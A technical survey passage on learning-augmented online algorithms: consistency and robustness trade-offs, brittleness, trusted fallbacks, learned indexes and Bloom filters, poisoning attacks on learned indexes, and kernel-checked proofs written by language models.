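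A case with two offers illustrates this limit. The first offer is always 1. The second is 1,000 with a probability of one in a thousand, and otherwise nothing, so the highest offer averages about 2. A seller who follows perfect predictions earns that full average. If the predictor is always wrong about the second offer, she refuses the 1 when nothing better is coming, accepts it when 1,000 is coming, and earns almost nothing. A seller who ignores the predictor earns half the optimum whether the predictions are true or false. If she mixes the two strategies, her average gain over ignoring the predictor when predictions are true equals her average loss when they are false.

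The limit is looser if the prediction never exceeds the true maximum. Brüstle and colleagues then guarantee a share of 1/2 when the prediction is uninformative and 3/4 when it is exact, and they show that no algorithm can guarantee more than 3/4 in the second case while keeping 1/2 in the first. These guarantees depend on the assumption about the learned component because their rule refuses every offer below the prediction, so an adversary could leave the seller with nothing by predicting a value above every offer. If overestimates stay within a known factor, they can handle them by first scaling the prediction down.

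### How a tiny error can cancel the benefit

Consistency measures how well an algorithm performs when its predictions are exact, which a trained model's predictions rarely are. *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) shows that an algorithm with the best possible trade-off between consistency and robustness can perform very poorly when a prediction is only slightly wrong. An algorithm is brittle if an arbitrarily small prediction error can push its ratio to the robustness bound.

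One example is one-way trading. A trader converts dollars into euros over a period of unknown length, at rates between 1 and a known maximum *M*. She may change part of her money at each rate, and must change whatever is left at the last rate, which may be 1. She has a forecast of the highest rate. To profit as much as possible if the forecast is exact, she changes only as much as her robustness bound requires while the rate rises and saves the rest for the forecast rate. If the rate peaks a fraction of a cent below the forecast and then collapses, she has to change the money she saved at the low final rate.

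Elenter and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal algorithm for this problem is brittle. When *M* is 100, a trader without a forecast can achieve a ratio of about 3.6. A trader who accepts a robustness of 4 to use a forecast can end up with a ratio of 4 even when the forecast is almost perfect.

Scheduling algorithms can have the same weakness. Benomar and Perchet describe a concurrent algorithm that comes close to their frontier but returns to round-robin as soon as one job's length differs from its prediction. Since predicted lengths are never perfectly accurate, they expect it to behave like round-robin in practice. Their own randomized algorithm, the last row of the table, also does this at the first wrong prediction. Their deterministic algorithm uses only the predicted order, so errors that don't change the order do no harm.

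### Repairs and their costs

Brittleness is sometimes a fault of the particular algorithm. In one-max search, a trader has to change all her money at a single price. If prices range from 1 to 100, she can guarantee a tenth of the peak without a forecast by accepting the first price of 10 or more. If she uses a forecast of the peak, her performance is measured by the worst-case ratio of the peak to what she gets. This ratio is called consistency when the forecast is correct and robustness when it may be wrong. The product of the two is at least 100, so a consistency of 5 with a robustness of 20 is Pareto-optimal.

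The algorithm in *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021) achieves this pair, but for every forecast of 20 or more it waits for a price of 20. If the forecast is 20 and the peak is 19.99, the trader refuses every price and may have to take 1 at the end. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (Benomar, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to a jump in the lowest acceptable price, from about 7.4 for forecasts just under 20 to 20 for a forecast of exactly 20. In the 2025 algorithm, the lowest acceptable price rises gradually and reaches 20 only when the forecast is 100. In the same example, the trader now accepts the first price above 7.4, which is more than a third of the peak.

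The pair of 5 and 20 is unchanged, but the new rule earns less on some exact forecasts. If the peak really is 20, the old rule earns 20 and the new one may earn only 7.4. Consistency does not reflect this difference because it measures only the worst result among all exact forecasts.

For one-way trading, where every Pareto-optimal algorithm is brittle, Elenter and colleagues let the user specify a profile, which lists the ratios she will accept for different ranges of the true peak. A procedure then checks whether any algorithm can meet the profile and, if so, supplies one. In their test, *M* was 100, the robustness was 4, and the profile asked for the best ratio that could hold whenever the peak was within 10% of the forecast. On 100 artificial worst-case sequences in this range, their algorithm did 20% to 50% better than the Pareto-optimal one when the peak fell short of the forecast and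 10% to 20% worse when the peak exceeded it. The average gain was 22%. With an exact forecast, the Pareto-optimal algorithm still does better.

Random padding is another repair. In line search, a searcher looks for a target on an infinite line without knowing its direction or distance. One Pareto-optimal algorithm doubles the search distance at each turn and places the turns so that one falls exactly at the predicted position. The searcher walks at most 3 times the target's distance when the prediction is exact, and at most 9 times that distance however wrong the prediction is. But if the target lies one step beyond the predicted position, the searcher turns back just short of it and ends up walking close to 9 times the target's distance.

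In their 2025 paper on trade-offs, Benomar and Perchet have the searcher overshoot by a random amount. With an average overshoot of 10%, the expected ratio rises to at most 3.2 when the prediction is exact, but it is at most 4.4 when the prediction falls 1% short. The limit of 9 still holds. The same idea has greater drawbacks in one-max search, where it worsens both consistency and robustness.

The usual definitions judge an algorithm by its worst forecast, which can leave room for improvement on others. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) looks for the best trade-off for each forecast separately. Suppose *B* = 100, λ = 0.1 and the forecast is 105 days. Kumar and colleagues' rule buys on day 10, with a ratio of 1.09 if the forecast is right and up to 10.9 if it is wrong. Waiting until day 106 lowers the ratio to 1.05 if the forecast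 is right, since even buying on day 1 would save the skier only 5, and to at most 2.05 if it is wrong. This does not contradict the lower bound, whose proof uses forecasts longer than (1 + λ)*B*, here 110 days.

For forecasts below *B*, Li and colleagues buy on day *B* instead of day *B*/λ. This lowers the worst ratio from 11 to 1.99 without changing the result for exact forecasts, but it gives up smoothness. For problems with continuous predictions, such as prices, they also propose defining consistency as the worst ratio within an error that the user considers normal. For one-max search, they derive algorithms that make the best trade-off between this broader consistency and robustness.

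### Who sets the trust parameter, and on what evidence

Whoever sets λ decides how much loss a wrong prediction may cause, so the people who bear that loss or answer for it should set λ. The learned component must have no influence on it. The proofs assume that λ is fixed, and a component that could push λ toward zero while making a false prediction could raise the cap of 1 + 1/λ without limit.

In Li and colleagues' method, the user sets the largest ratio she can tolerate, and the algorithm then finds the best consistency that this cap allows for the forecast at hand. A skier who can accept a ratio of 3 sets λ to 0.5 and needs no evidence about the predictor. Starting from a cap is the only way of choosing that stays within the worst-case setting.

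A record of past forecasts can help refine the balance between using good predictions and guarding against bad ones. Elenter and colleagues suggest that a trader base her profile on historical rates and the accuracy of earlier predictions, and that she guard more against a market that falls short of the forecast than one that exceeds it. For ski rental, Benomar and Perchet cite a method that minimizes expected cost when the skier knows how often the forecast falls on the right side of *B*. They also find that tuning the rule for the greatest smoothness raises the expected cost.

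The hit rate alone may not be enough to choose λ, because the cost of a false forecast depends on how short the season turns out to be. Suppose *B* = 100 and every season wrongly forecast to be long lasts ten days. Compared with λ = 0.5, λ = 0.1 saves 40 when a long forecast is right and loses 99 when it is wrong. It is therefore cheaper on average only if more than 71% of long forecasts are right. If those short seasons lasted nine days instead, λ = 0.1 would lose nothing, because the skier would not yet have bought.

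Good test results can also mislead. *Learning-augmented Online Algorithm for Two-level Ski-rental Problem* (2024) describes models that predicted demand with an average error of at most 5% on test data. Following their predictions blindly worked well until the researchers added a bias to imitate a change in conditions. Performance then fell much further than it did under more cautious settings. The drop was abrupt when forecasts were too high and more gradual when they were too low. For a brittle algorithm, even a true error rate of 1% doesn't justify trusting predictions more, because after any error only the robustness bound applies.

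Brüstle and colleagues' results show that a seller can guarantee more when she knows how accurate her prediction is. If she knows that it is always at least 80% of the highest offer and never above it, she can guarantee 83% of the optimum. Their algorithm for a seller who does not know this guarantees at most 70%.

A skier can change λ between seasons based on any evidence, and each season's bound of 1 + 1/λ will hold for the value she started that season with. The bound does not cover changes to λ during a season.

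## Falling back to a trusted algorithm

A trust parameter that stays fixed for the whole run cannot adjust when a predictor turns out to be bad partway through, but a trusted core can hand control to a fallback. A prediction-following algorithm can be combined with a fallback in several ways, some of which give no worst-case guarantee.

### Mixing, tuning and switching

The simplest combination is a random choice made once. Before the run, the core picks the fallback with probability λ and the prediction-following algorithm with probability 1 − λ, and keeps to that choice until the end. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the expected cost is then

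E[cost] = (1 − λ) · E[cost of following the predictions] + λ · E[cost of the fallback].

If the first cost has no upper limit, neither does the sum, however close λ is to 1. Suppose a skier follows the break-even rule with probability 99% and trusts the forecast blindly with probability 1%. Skis cost 100, the forecast is for a short season, and the season lasts a million days. Her expected cost is 1% of 1,000,000 plus 99% of 199, or about 10,200, while the optimal cost is 100. A season ten times as long would cost her almost ten times as much.

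A mixture does protect against loss when rewards cannot fall below zero. The seller can guarantee half the optimum by ignoring her prediction. If she ignores it only half the time, she still keeps at least a quarter of the optimum, because following it at worst earns nothing.

Kumar and colleagues' ski-rental rule also has a parameter λ, but it is a single rule rather than a mixture, and λ changes the purchase day. Its bound holds in every season because the skier never rents beyond day *B*/λ.

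Switching means changing algorithms during the run. The decision to switch can use evidence that did not exist at the start, but the algorithm that takes over has to continue from whatever state the other one left.

### Two caches with different contents

In caching, a core can let the learned policy manage the real cache while it simulates a trusted policy on the same requests. The simulation only needs to track which pages the trusted policy would be holding and how many misses it would have had.

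In the two-page example, the learned policy keeps *a* while the requests alternate between *b* and *c*, so it misses 1,000 times a round. A simulated policy that evicts the least recently used page (LRU) misses three times. The counts are far apart after a dozen requests, so the core can switch early in the first round.

At that moment the real cache holds *a* and one of the other pages, while the simulated cache holds *b* and *c*. The trusted policy's low miss count assumes the simulated contents, so the core has to load the missing page to match them, which adds one miss. In a cache of 100 pages, the real and simulated contents may have nothing in common, and switching can take 100 loads. The core can delay each load until someone requests the page, but it may still have to make all of them. Switching 1,000 times could add 100,000 misses that appear in neither policy's count, so a valid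 proof has to include the misses from every switch.

*Better and Simpler Learning-Augmented Online Caching* (Wei, 2020) combines an algorithm that blindly follows the predictions with a standard caching algorithm, treating both as black boxes. With LRU as the standard algorithm and a cache of *k* pages, the competitive ratio is at most 2 when predictions are exact and at most 2*k* when they are arbitrary, or 200 for a cache of 100 pages. Each bound is twice that of the algorithm that does better in that case. Wei shows that this combination is optimal among deterministic algorithms, up to constant factors.

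### Combining algorithms as black boxes

*Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to all metrical task systems. In these problems, an algorithm tries to minimize the total distance it moves between states plus a penalty for each task, which depends on the state it is in when it handles the task. In caching, the states are the possible contents of the cache.

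The predictor recommends a state at each step. Antoniadis and colleagues chose this kind of prediction because forecasts of request times are too weak in general. If some pages take more resources to load than others, even an algorithm that knows the exact request times has a competitive ratio that grows with log *k*, which algorithms can achieve without predictions.

The prediction-following algorithm moves to the recommended state unless a nearby state handles the current task at a much lower cost. Its total cost is at most OFF + 4η, where OFF is the cost of some good offline solution and η is the total distance between the recommended states and that solution's states. Since η can be arbitrarily large, the algorithm needs a fallback.

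The deterministic combination simulates both algorithms. It follows one until that algorithm's simulated cost passes 1, then the other until its cost passes 2, then the first again until its cost passes 4, and keeps doubling the limit. Each switch costs the distance between the two simulated states. Both algorithms start in the same state, so this distance is at most the sum of their simulated costs so far.

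The argument is the same as in line search, with the two algorithms in place of the two directions. The combination's cost is at most 9 times that of the better algorithm, and this factor remains in the guarantee even when the predictions are perfect.

A randomized combination does better in long runs. It gives each algorithm a probability, shifts probability gradually toward the cheaper one, and switches no more often than the shift requires. For a chosen ε, its expected cost is at most

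(1 + ε) · (cost of the better algorithm) + O(*D*/ε),

where *D* is the largest distance between any two states. For a cache of 100 pages, *D* is 100, so with ε = 0.01 the last term is a constant multiple of 10,000 misses. That is negligible if the better algorithm misses ten million times, but it could exceed the whole cost of a short run.

### Detecting mistakes earlier

Comparing running totals can be a slow way to detect a bad predictor. LRU may itself miss far more often than the optimum, and Chen and colleagues, who designed GUARD, note that a learned policy can make many errors before it falls behind LRU. An earlier method, F&R, recomputes the optimal solution for all past requests at every miss. This detects errors precisely and gives full consistency, but the work per request grows with the length of the run. *Toward Robust and Efficient ML-Based GPU Caching for Modern Inference*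 (2025) calls the method infeasible for real-time systems.

GUARD avoids this work by checking only whether an evicted page is requested again in the same phase. It does not run a second policy, so it has no second cache to move to.

The proof of GUARD's bound uses *c*, the number of new pages in a phase, meaning distinct pages requested in the phase that were not in the cache when it began. An optimal algorithm misses at least half the sum of *c* over all phases. GUARD loads each new page at most twice in a phase, because it guards the page after the second load. Its random evictions keep the expected misses on old pages to at most (H_k + 1)*c*. The expected total for the phase is therefore at most (H_k + 3)*c*, which gives a competitive ratio of 2H_k + 6.

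A more careful count lowers the ratio to 2H_(k−1) + 2, which is GUARD's exact worst case and is still about 12.4 for a cache of 100 pages. The bound doesn't include the computation needed for predictions, but when the predictor predicts request times, the number of calls to it is at most a constant multiple of the optimal number of misses.

Chen and colleagues also tested GUARD on 13 recorded sequences of memory requests, using a simple predictor based on how likely each page is to be requested again. Following the predictor blindly produced 1.40 times the optimal number of misses on average. Switching between the predictor and Marker, a standard randomized algorithm, produced 1.29 times the optimum, and GUARD produced 1.23 times.

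Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging*, have since removed most of GUARD's penalty for using predictions. Their algorithm tracks every set of pages that an optimal solution could have in the cache after the requests so far. An algorithm that always holds one of these sets can achieve H_k, the best possible ratio without predictions. The new algorithm uses predictions to guide its evictions, and has full consistency and a robustness of H_k plus a constant independent of cache size. They argue that reaching H_k exactly would mean following the older algorithm and ignoring predictions entirely.

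The table compares the guarantees for a cache of 100 pages, calculated from the published formulas.

| Method | Ratio with exact predictions | Ratio with arbitrary predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Blind trust | 1 | No limit |
| Deterministic switching with LRU | 2 | 200 |
| Deterministic switching with Marker | 2 | 18.7 |
| Randomized switching with an optimal fallback, ε = 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.7, plus an additive term of order 1,000 misses |
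| GUARD | 1 | 12.4 |
| The 2026 algorithm | 1 | 5.2 plus a constant |

An algorithm can also change how much it trusts the predictor during a run and still have a proven bound. Antoniadis and colleagues' caching algorithm, Trust&Doubt, links each new page in a phase to a page that the predictor would evict. It follows the advice at first. If the evicted page is then requested, the algorithm stops following the advice for the rest of a set interval and doubles the length of the next interval. A phase includes first requests for only *k* different pages, so with *k* = 100 the doubling limits such mistakes to about seven for each new page. The competitive ratio grows with the logarithm of the prediction error and never exceeds order log *k*.

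### Low regret and robustness

A core with several predictors can give each one a weight and shift weight toward those that have done best. Standard methods guarantee that the regret, the total loss over *T* rounds minus that of the best of *M* predictors, is at most order √(*T* log *M*). The average regret per round therefore tends to zero as *T* grows.

Zhao and colleagues stress that low regret does not imply robustness if the pool contains only unreliable predictors. If all ten predictors in a pool make the mistake that ruined the two-page cache, a core with no regret would still miss 1,000 times a round when the optimum is two misses.

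Adding a trusted algorithm to the pool gives the core something better to follow, but it does not guarantee robustness by itself. The losses have to measure what the system is meant to minimize. Average prediction error is unsuitable because the predictor in the two-page example would score well, being off by only one position per request. The proof also has to account for moves between states, and the regret has to be small compared with the optimum. Over a million requests, a regret of √*T* is 1,000 extra misses, which hardly matters if the optimum is 100,000 misses but is 100 times the optimum if the optimum is ten.

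The randomized combination for metrical task systems meets these conditions in long runs, because the fallback is one of the algorithms it combines and its bound includes the cost of moving. It needs to know the cost each algorithm would have incurred, including the one it is not following. In caching, these costs are easy to simulate as long as future requests do not depend on the real cache's contents. If a client reacts to the cache's behavior, the simulated miss count may be for a sequence of requests that would never have occurred under the fallback.

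### Deadlines and slow classifiers

*The Safe and Effective Use of Low-Assurance Predictions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues, 2023) proposes using algorithms with predictions in systems such as self-driving cars. These systems must meet hard constraints, such as deadlines, no matter how much a violation would save. The paper therefore treats robustness as a requirement. An engineer specifies the largest acceptable ratio, and the designer looks for the best consistency within that limit.

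The first example is a processor that has to finish a job within 10 units of time. The job needs at most 8 units of work, and a predictor estimates 5. Power use rises with the square of the speed, so running slowly saves energy. Without a prediction, the sensible plan is to run at a speed of 0.8, which finishes even the longest job on time. The engineer allows at most 1.1 times the energy this plan uses. The limit is relative to this plan rather than the optimum because the job can be arbitrarily short, so no algorithm can guarantee energy use within a fixed multiple of the optimum.

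The algorithm starts at a speed of about 0.66, which would complete 5 units of work by time 7.6. If the job is still running then, the processor speeds up to 1.25, fast enough to complete another 3 units by the deadline. A job of 5 units or fewer uses 17.8% less energy than under the plan. The saving disappears at about 6.6 units, and a job of 8 units uses 10% more energy. The processor meets the deadline even if the prediction is wrong, as long as no job exceeds 8 units.

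Time 7.6 is the latest the processor can switch to the fallback without using too much energy. If it waited until time 8, it would need a speed of 1.5, and the longest job would use 1.19 times the energy of the plan. At time 10, no speed would be enough to finish on time. The example assumes that the processor has no top speed. With a top speed of 1, the last 3 units of work would take 3 units of time, so the processor would have to switch by time 7, and the saving would fall to about 11%.

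The second example combines a fast learned classifier, which sometimes answers "I don't know", with a slower trusted one that handles those cases. The prediction is the probability that the fast classifier will give an answer. Suppose the fast classifier takes 70 milliseconds and the trusted one takes 100. Trying the fast one first can take up to 1.7 times as long as the best choice, and going straight to the trusted one can take up to 1.43 times as long. If the engineer allows a ratio of 2, the algorithm can do either, and it tries the fast classifier first when its predicted chance of answering is above 70%. If she allows only 1.5, the algorithm has to go straight to the trusted classifier, whatever the prediction. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a prediction is never useful when the permitted ratio is at or below the golden ratio, about 1.618.

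The bound on the classifiers covers only the average time to an answer. The trusted classifier never receives an input that the fast one has answered confidently, so an adversary that replaced the fast classifier could give confident wrong answers, and nothing in this design would correct them.

*The Safe and Effective Use of Optimistic Period Predictions* (Baruah, Ekberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to recurring tasks, whose timing parameters engineers usually set very conservatively for safety.

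### Actions that cannot be undone

A cache can recover from a bad eviction because the slow memory still has a copy of the page. If the evicted copy were the only one, no fallback algorithm could serve the next request for that page, however quickly it took over.

Antoniadis and colleagues note that their methods also work outside metrical task systems, as long as the core can simulate all the algorithms and bound the cost of switching between them. The randomized bound depends on the switching cost through *D*, the largest distance between two states. If the learned component can reach a state from which there is no way back, *D* is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

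*AdaSwitch* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar condition, bounded influence, which requires that past requests and actions change the best achievable future result by no more than a fixed amount. A hotel booking meets this condition because the room becomes free again when the guest leaves. The algorithm starts with a trusted method and switches to a plan based on predicted requests when the requests so far meet a switching condition. It switches back if the accumulated prediction error passes a threshold, and it can repeat this cycle many times. Each switch loses only a bounded amount, so with perfect predictions the guarantee approaches that of the offline method used for planning as the optimum grows. With arbitrary predictions, it stays close to the trusted method's guarantee.

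An algorithm can take some irreversible actions and still keep a worst-case guarantee. A skier cannot return her skis, but she can lose no more than their price, and the rule for when to buy already accounts for that loss. Similarly, a trader who cannot change her euros back into dollars is protected under any forecast if she makes the exchanges needed to meet her robustness bound.

The seller who refuses an offer is in a worse position. If she then stops trusting the prediction, her fallback algorithm can accept only later offers, which may all be poor, so any protection has to apply before she refuses.

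GUARD can wait for evidence of a mistake because each bad eviction causes only a limited number of extra misses. When a single action can do unlimited harm, the core has to block it in advance.

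## Learned indexes, filters and other answers that can be checked

GUARD can only limit the total damage from bad evictions. A trusted core can give a stronger guarantee if it can check each answer before anyone uses it, as the one in Sha's sorting system can. A wrong prediction then uses extra time or memory, but the system never returns a wrong answer.

With a timer, a check and a fallback, as in that system, every output of the learned component satisfies

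total time ≤ time limit + time for the check + time for the fallback.

When the answer is right, the last term disappears. The time limit acts as a trust parameter, since a longer limit gives the component a better chance of success but wastes more time if it fails. The design is worthwhile only if checking an answer is much faster than solving the problem, and it depends on a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer.

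### Program checkers and certifying algorithms

Computer scientists studied this arrangement long before anyone applied it to machine learning. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checking. A checker tests the one answer a program has just given, rather than proving that the program is correct on every input. As part of the test, it may run the untrusted program again on other inputs.

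One of their examples is checking whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their nodes. Suppose the program reports that they differ. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, scrambles its labels, and runs the program to test whether the result matches the first network. If the networks differ, a correct program's answer always identifies the one the checker picked. If they are the same, the scrambled copy contains no trace of the pick, so the answer agrees with it with probability one half. A false report that the networks differ therefore survives 20 rounds with probability below one in a million, whatever the program does. As with GUARD, the probability comes from the core's own random choices.

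A certifying algorithm makes the checker's work easier by returning evidence along with its answer. For example, a program might report that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and give the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21 as evidence. The user can confirm by division that 21 divides both numbers. The equation shows that any common divisor must also divide 21, so none can be larger. The user can therefore accept the answer without knowing how the program found it.

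### Searching outward from a guess

A learned index needs even less evidence, because the core can read the key stored at a position and compare it with the key being looked up. The model in Kraska and colleagues' index estimates how many keys in a sorted array come before a given key. *The PGM-index* (Ferragina and Vinciguerra, 2019) treats each key as a point on a graph, with the key on the horizontal axis and its position on the vertical. If the keys are consecutive whole numbers starting at *a*, key *k* is at position *k* − *a*, and one straight line locates every key, however many there are. Real keys only roughly follow such lines. In an example with 14 keys, the line puts key 37 at position 7, although its first copy is at position 5.

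The core then has to correct the guess, and many learned indexes do this with exponential search (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026, *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*). The search compares the key with the entry at the guessed position to find which direction to look. It then checks entries at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in that direction until it reaches or passes the key, and runs a binary search between the last two positions it checked.

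Let *d* be the distance between the guess and the true position. The jumps reach or pass the key after about log₂ *d* + 1 comparisons. The last gap is shorter than *d*, so the binary search adds at most about log₂ *d* − 1. With the first comparison, the total is

about 2 log₂ *d* + 1.

In a table of a million keys, an error of 8 positions costs about 7 comparisons, an error of 1,000 about 21, and the largest possible error about 41. A binary search of the whole table, without a model, takes 20. The model saves comparisons as long as its error is below about 700 positions. An adversary that chose the model's guess could little more than double the number of comparisons.

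If the key is not in the table, the search ends between the two neighboring keys that would surround it, which proves that it is absent. All of this assumes that the array is sorted. The count excludes the time the model takes to produce its guess.

### The PGM-index

Ferragina and Vinciguerra's PGM-index limits the error in advance. It covers the keys with straight line segments, each of which must predict the position of every key in its range to within a chosen number ε. The construction algorithm extends each segment as far as this limit allows before starting the next, and produces the fewest possible segments in time proportional to the number of keys.

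The number of segments *m* needed for *n* keys is at most *n*/(2ε), rounded up, however irregular the keys are. This is because a horizontal line halfway up the range of positions of any 2ε consecutive keys is within ε of every position, so one segment can always cover at least 2ε keys.

To find the right segment, the algorithm puts the first key of each segment in a much smaller table and covers that table with segments too. It repeats this until one segment is left at the top. A lookup starts there. At each level, the current segment gives an approximate position in the level below, and a binary search over about 2ε positions finds the exact one. The query time is O(log *m* + log ε). Since *m* is at most about *n*/(2ε), the sum is at most about log(*n*/2), so the index is never slower than ordinary binary search by more than a constant factor.

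Kraska and colleagues' original design has no such bound. Zhao and colleagues treat learned data structures in general as evidence related to the theory of learning-augmented algorithms but not part of it, and they do not count average or measured gains as guarantees.

Searching only within ε of the guess is safe because the segments were built by an algorithm that has been proved correct. If an adversary could replace the segments afterward, a key might lie outside the search window, and the index would wrongly report it missing. A core that did not rely on the segments would first check that the keys at the two ends of the window enclose the target key, and would search the whole table if they did not.

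The index is faster on ordinary data than its worst-case bound implies. *Why Are Learned Indexes So Effective but Sometimes Ineffective?* (Liu, 2024) proves that a lookup takes O(log log *n*) time with high probability. For a million keys, log₂ *n* is about 20 and log₂ log₂ *n* is about 4. This statistical guarantee does not cover keys that an attacker has chosen.

Worst-case guarantees for a table that changes can require a lot of memory. *Dynamic Indexing Through Learned Indices with Worst-case Guarantees* (2025) compares a new updatable index with an existing method for adding updates to the PGM-index. The new index used nearly 7 times as much memory on geometric data and close to 8.5 times as much on random data. Under adversarial updates, the two used about the same amount.

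### Filters with a backup

A Bloom filter is a compact array of bits that records which items belong to a set. If it returns "no" for an item, the item is certainly not in the set, but it sometimes returns "yes" for an item that is not there. Engineers often put one in front of a slow database to avoid pointless lookups.

In a learned Bloom filter, a classifier scores each item and the filter answers "yes" if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise it consults a backup, an ordinary Bloom filter built from all the members of the set that the classifier scored too low. Every member therefore gets a "yes" from one or the other, even if the classifier is useless. If the classifier wrongly accepts a share *p* of outside items and the backup wrongly accepts a share *b* of those it receives, the overall rate of false alarms is

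*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose the set has a million members. An ordinary filter with a 1% false-alarm rate needs about 1.2 megabytes. If a classifier recognizes half of the members with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the backup has to store only the other half. If the backup's false-alarm rate is also 0.5%, the total rate is again about 1%, and the backup needs about 0.7 megabytes. The learned filter saves memory if the classifier takes up less than the remaining half megabyte.

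*p* is estimated from test queries, so its guarantee is only statistical. An adversary that supplied the classifier could make it accept everything, and every item outside the set would then cause a false alarm. Mitzenmacher's "sandwiched" design prevents this by putting another ordinary filter in front of the classifier. Only items that pass this first filter reach the classifier, so the overall false alarm rate cannot exceed the first filter's own rate, at least for queries chosen without knowledge of that filter's random settings.

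The guarantee that no member gets a "no" also holds only if the classifier scores items just as it did when the engineers built the backup. If they retrain it without rebuilding the backup, some members that aren't in the backup can fall below the threshold, and the filter will answer "no" for them.

A false alarm from the filter merely wastes time if the system checks the database before making the final decision. If a browser used the filter alone to decide which sites to block, a false alarm would make it block a site wrongly.

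### What attackers have achieved

An attacker may not need access to the model, because anyone who can add records to a table can influence the model fitted to it. Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020) carried out the first study of such poisoning in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*. Their attack on a single fitted line raised its mean squared error up to 100-fold, which means a tenfold increase in the typical distance from the true position. They estimate that the index might then have to read up to ten times as many memory locations, but with exponential search, a tenfold increase in error adds only about seven comparisons. They measured errors rather than lookup times because the code of the original index was not public.

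In September 2026, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui described an attack on the PGM-index itself in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*. Their assumed attacker knows every genuine key and the value of ε, and adds keys before the engineers build the index. At ε = 128, adding 10% more keys to one data set of 200 million raised the number of segments 120-fold, from 663 to about 79,800. On the other data sets, the increase ranged from 1.46-fold to 24.5-fold. Adding the same number of random keys never multiplied the count by more than 2.42.

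Lookups took at most 1.22 times as long after the attack. On the data set with the largest increase, a lookup went from about 0.65 microseconds to 0.79, while a conventional B+-tree took 0.80 both before and after. The index lost almost all of its speed advantage, but it still took up only 1.2 megabytes, compared with 15.6 for the tree.

The same paper bounds how much worse an attack could be. Each added key can create at most one extra segment. A tighter bound, computed from the data, shows that no attack adding the same number of keys could produce more than 1.92 times as many segments as this one did. The index becomes more sensitive to poisoning as ε grows, but a larger ε also makes it more compact on regular data. Removing outliers is not an effective defense because the harmful keys look like genuine ones.

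An index can keep its proved bound and still lose its advantage. Suppose 35 segments cover a table of a million genuine keys with ε = 64, and an attacker adds 100,000 more keys. The largest increase in segments that Sato and colleagues measured at this ε was about 24-fold, which would give roughly 850 segments. The proof allows up to 8,594 for 1.1 million keys. The figures below count seven comparisons for each search of 128 positions and 24 bytes for each segment.

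| Index | Segments | Comparisons per lookup | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGM-index before the attack | 35 | 13 | 0.9 kB |
| PGM-index after a 24-fold increase | 850 | 17 | 21 kB |
| PGM-index in the worst case | 8,594 | 21 | 208 kB |
| Tree with one key and one pointer for every 128 records | None | 21 | 139 kB |

In every row, the prediction is within 64 positions of the right record, and the lookup finds it. In the worst case, however, the learned index needs as many comparisons as the tree and takes more memory, so there is no reason to use it.

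ALEX, a learned index that adapts as users add records, has no worst-case bound of this kind. In *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2023) used up all the host machine's memory with a few hundred insertions. Another attack cut throughput up to 1,641-fold by forcing the index to retrain its models repeatedly. ALEX checks its guesses as other learned indexes do, but checking does not help if the system runs out of memory before it can answer.

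Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, found much smaller effects. Keys added before the index was built slowed lookups by at most 3%, while keys added during use made them up to 2.8 times slower. Attackers who could not see inside the index eventually did about as much damage as those who could. Jue timed lookups separately from insertions, so these figures exclude the retraining work that Yang and colleagues' attack increases. Jue also notes that ordinary growth in unevenly distributed data can resemble an attack.

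A learned index can also leak information while answering correctly. Sato and colleagues' paper on linear regression cites work in which attackers time lookups to learn about the distribution of keys they are not allowed to see. The attack works even against the PGM-index, whose proof covers answers, running time and memory, but not secrecy.

### Proofs written by language models

A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq applies the same principle to mathematics. Someone states a theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. The proof can come from a language model, and the check requires no assumptions about that model. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

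Checking can confirm a proof that the model finds, but the model's failure to find one is not evidence that the theorem is false. A learned index can always fall back on searching the whole table, whereas a failed search for a proof leaves the question open.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a large example, a complete proof of the theorem in Lean that the company's model Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof came to 13 million lines and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Few people could read all of it, but a reader who trusts Lean's kernel needs to check only that the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, which fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2.

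Proofs about software usually need a longer statement. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026).

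EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a project that turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. A fuzz test shows only that a program did not crash on the inputs tried. For each of 239 test programs, Claude instead proved that every input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

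These guarantees depend on the kernel that checks the proofs and on a formal model of how a RISC-V processor and Linux behave. If the real machine behaves differently from the model, a program with a valid proof could still crash. The proofs cover only single-threaded programs running with a fixed amount of memory, and only the parts of each library that the test programs use. They do not rule out other kinds of bugs. Where Claude had to repair code before it could prove anything, the guarantee applies only to the repaired version.

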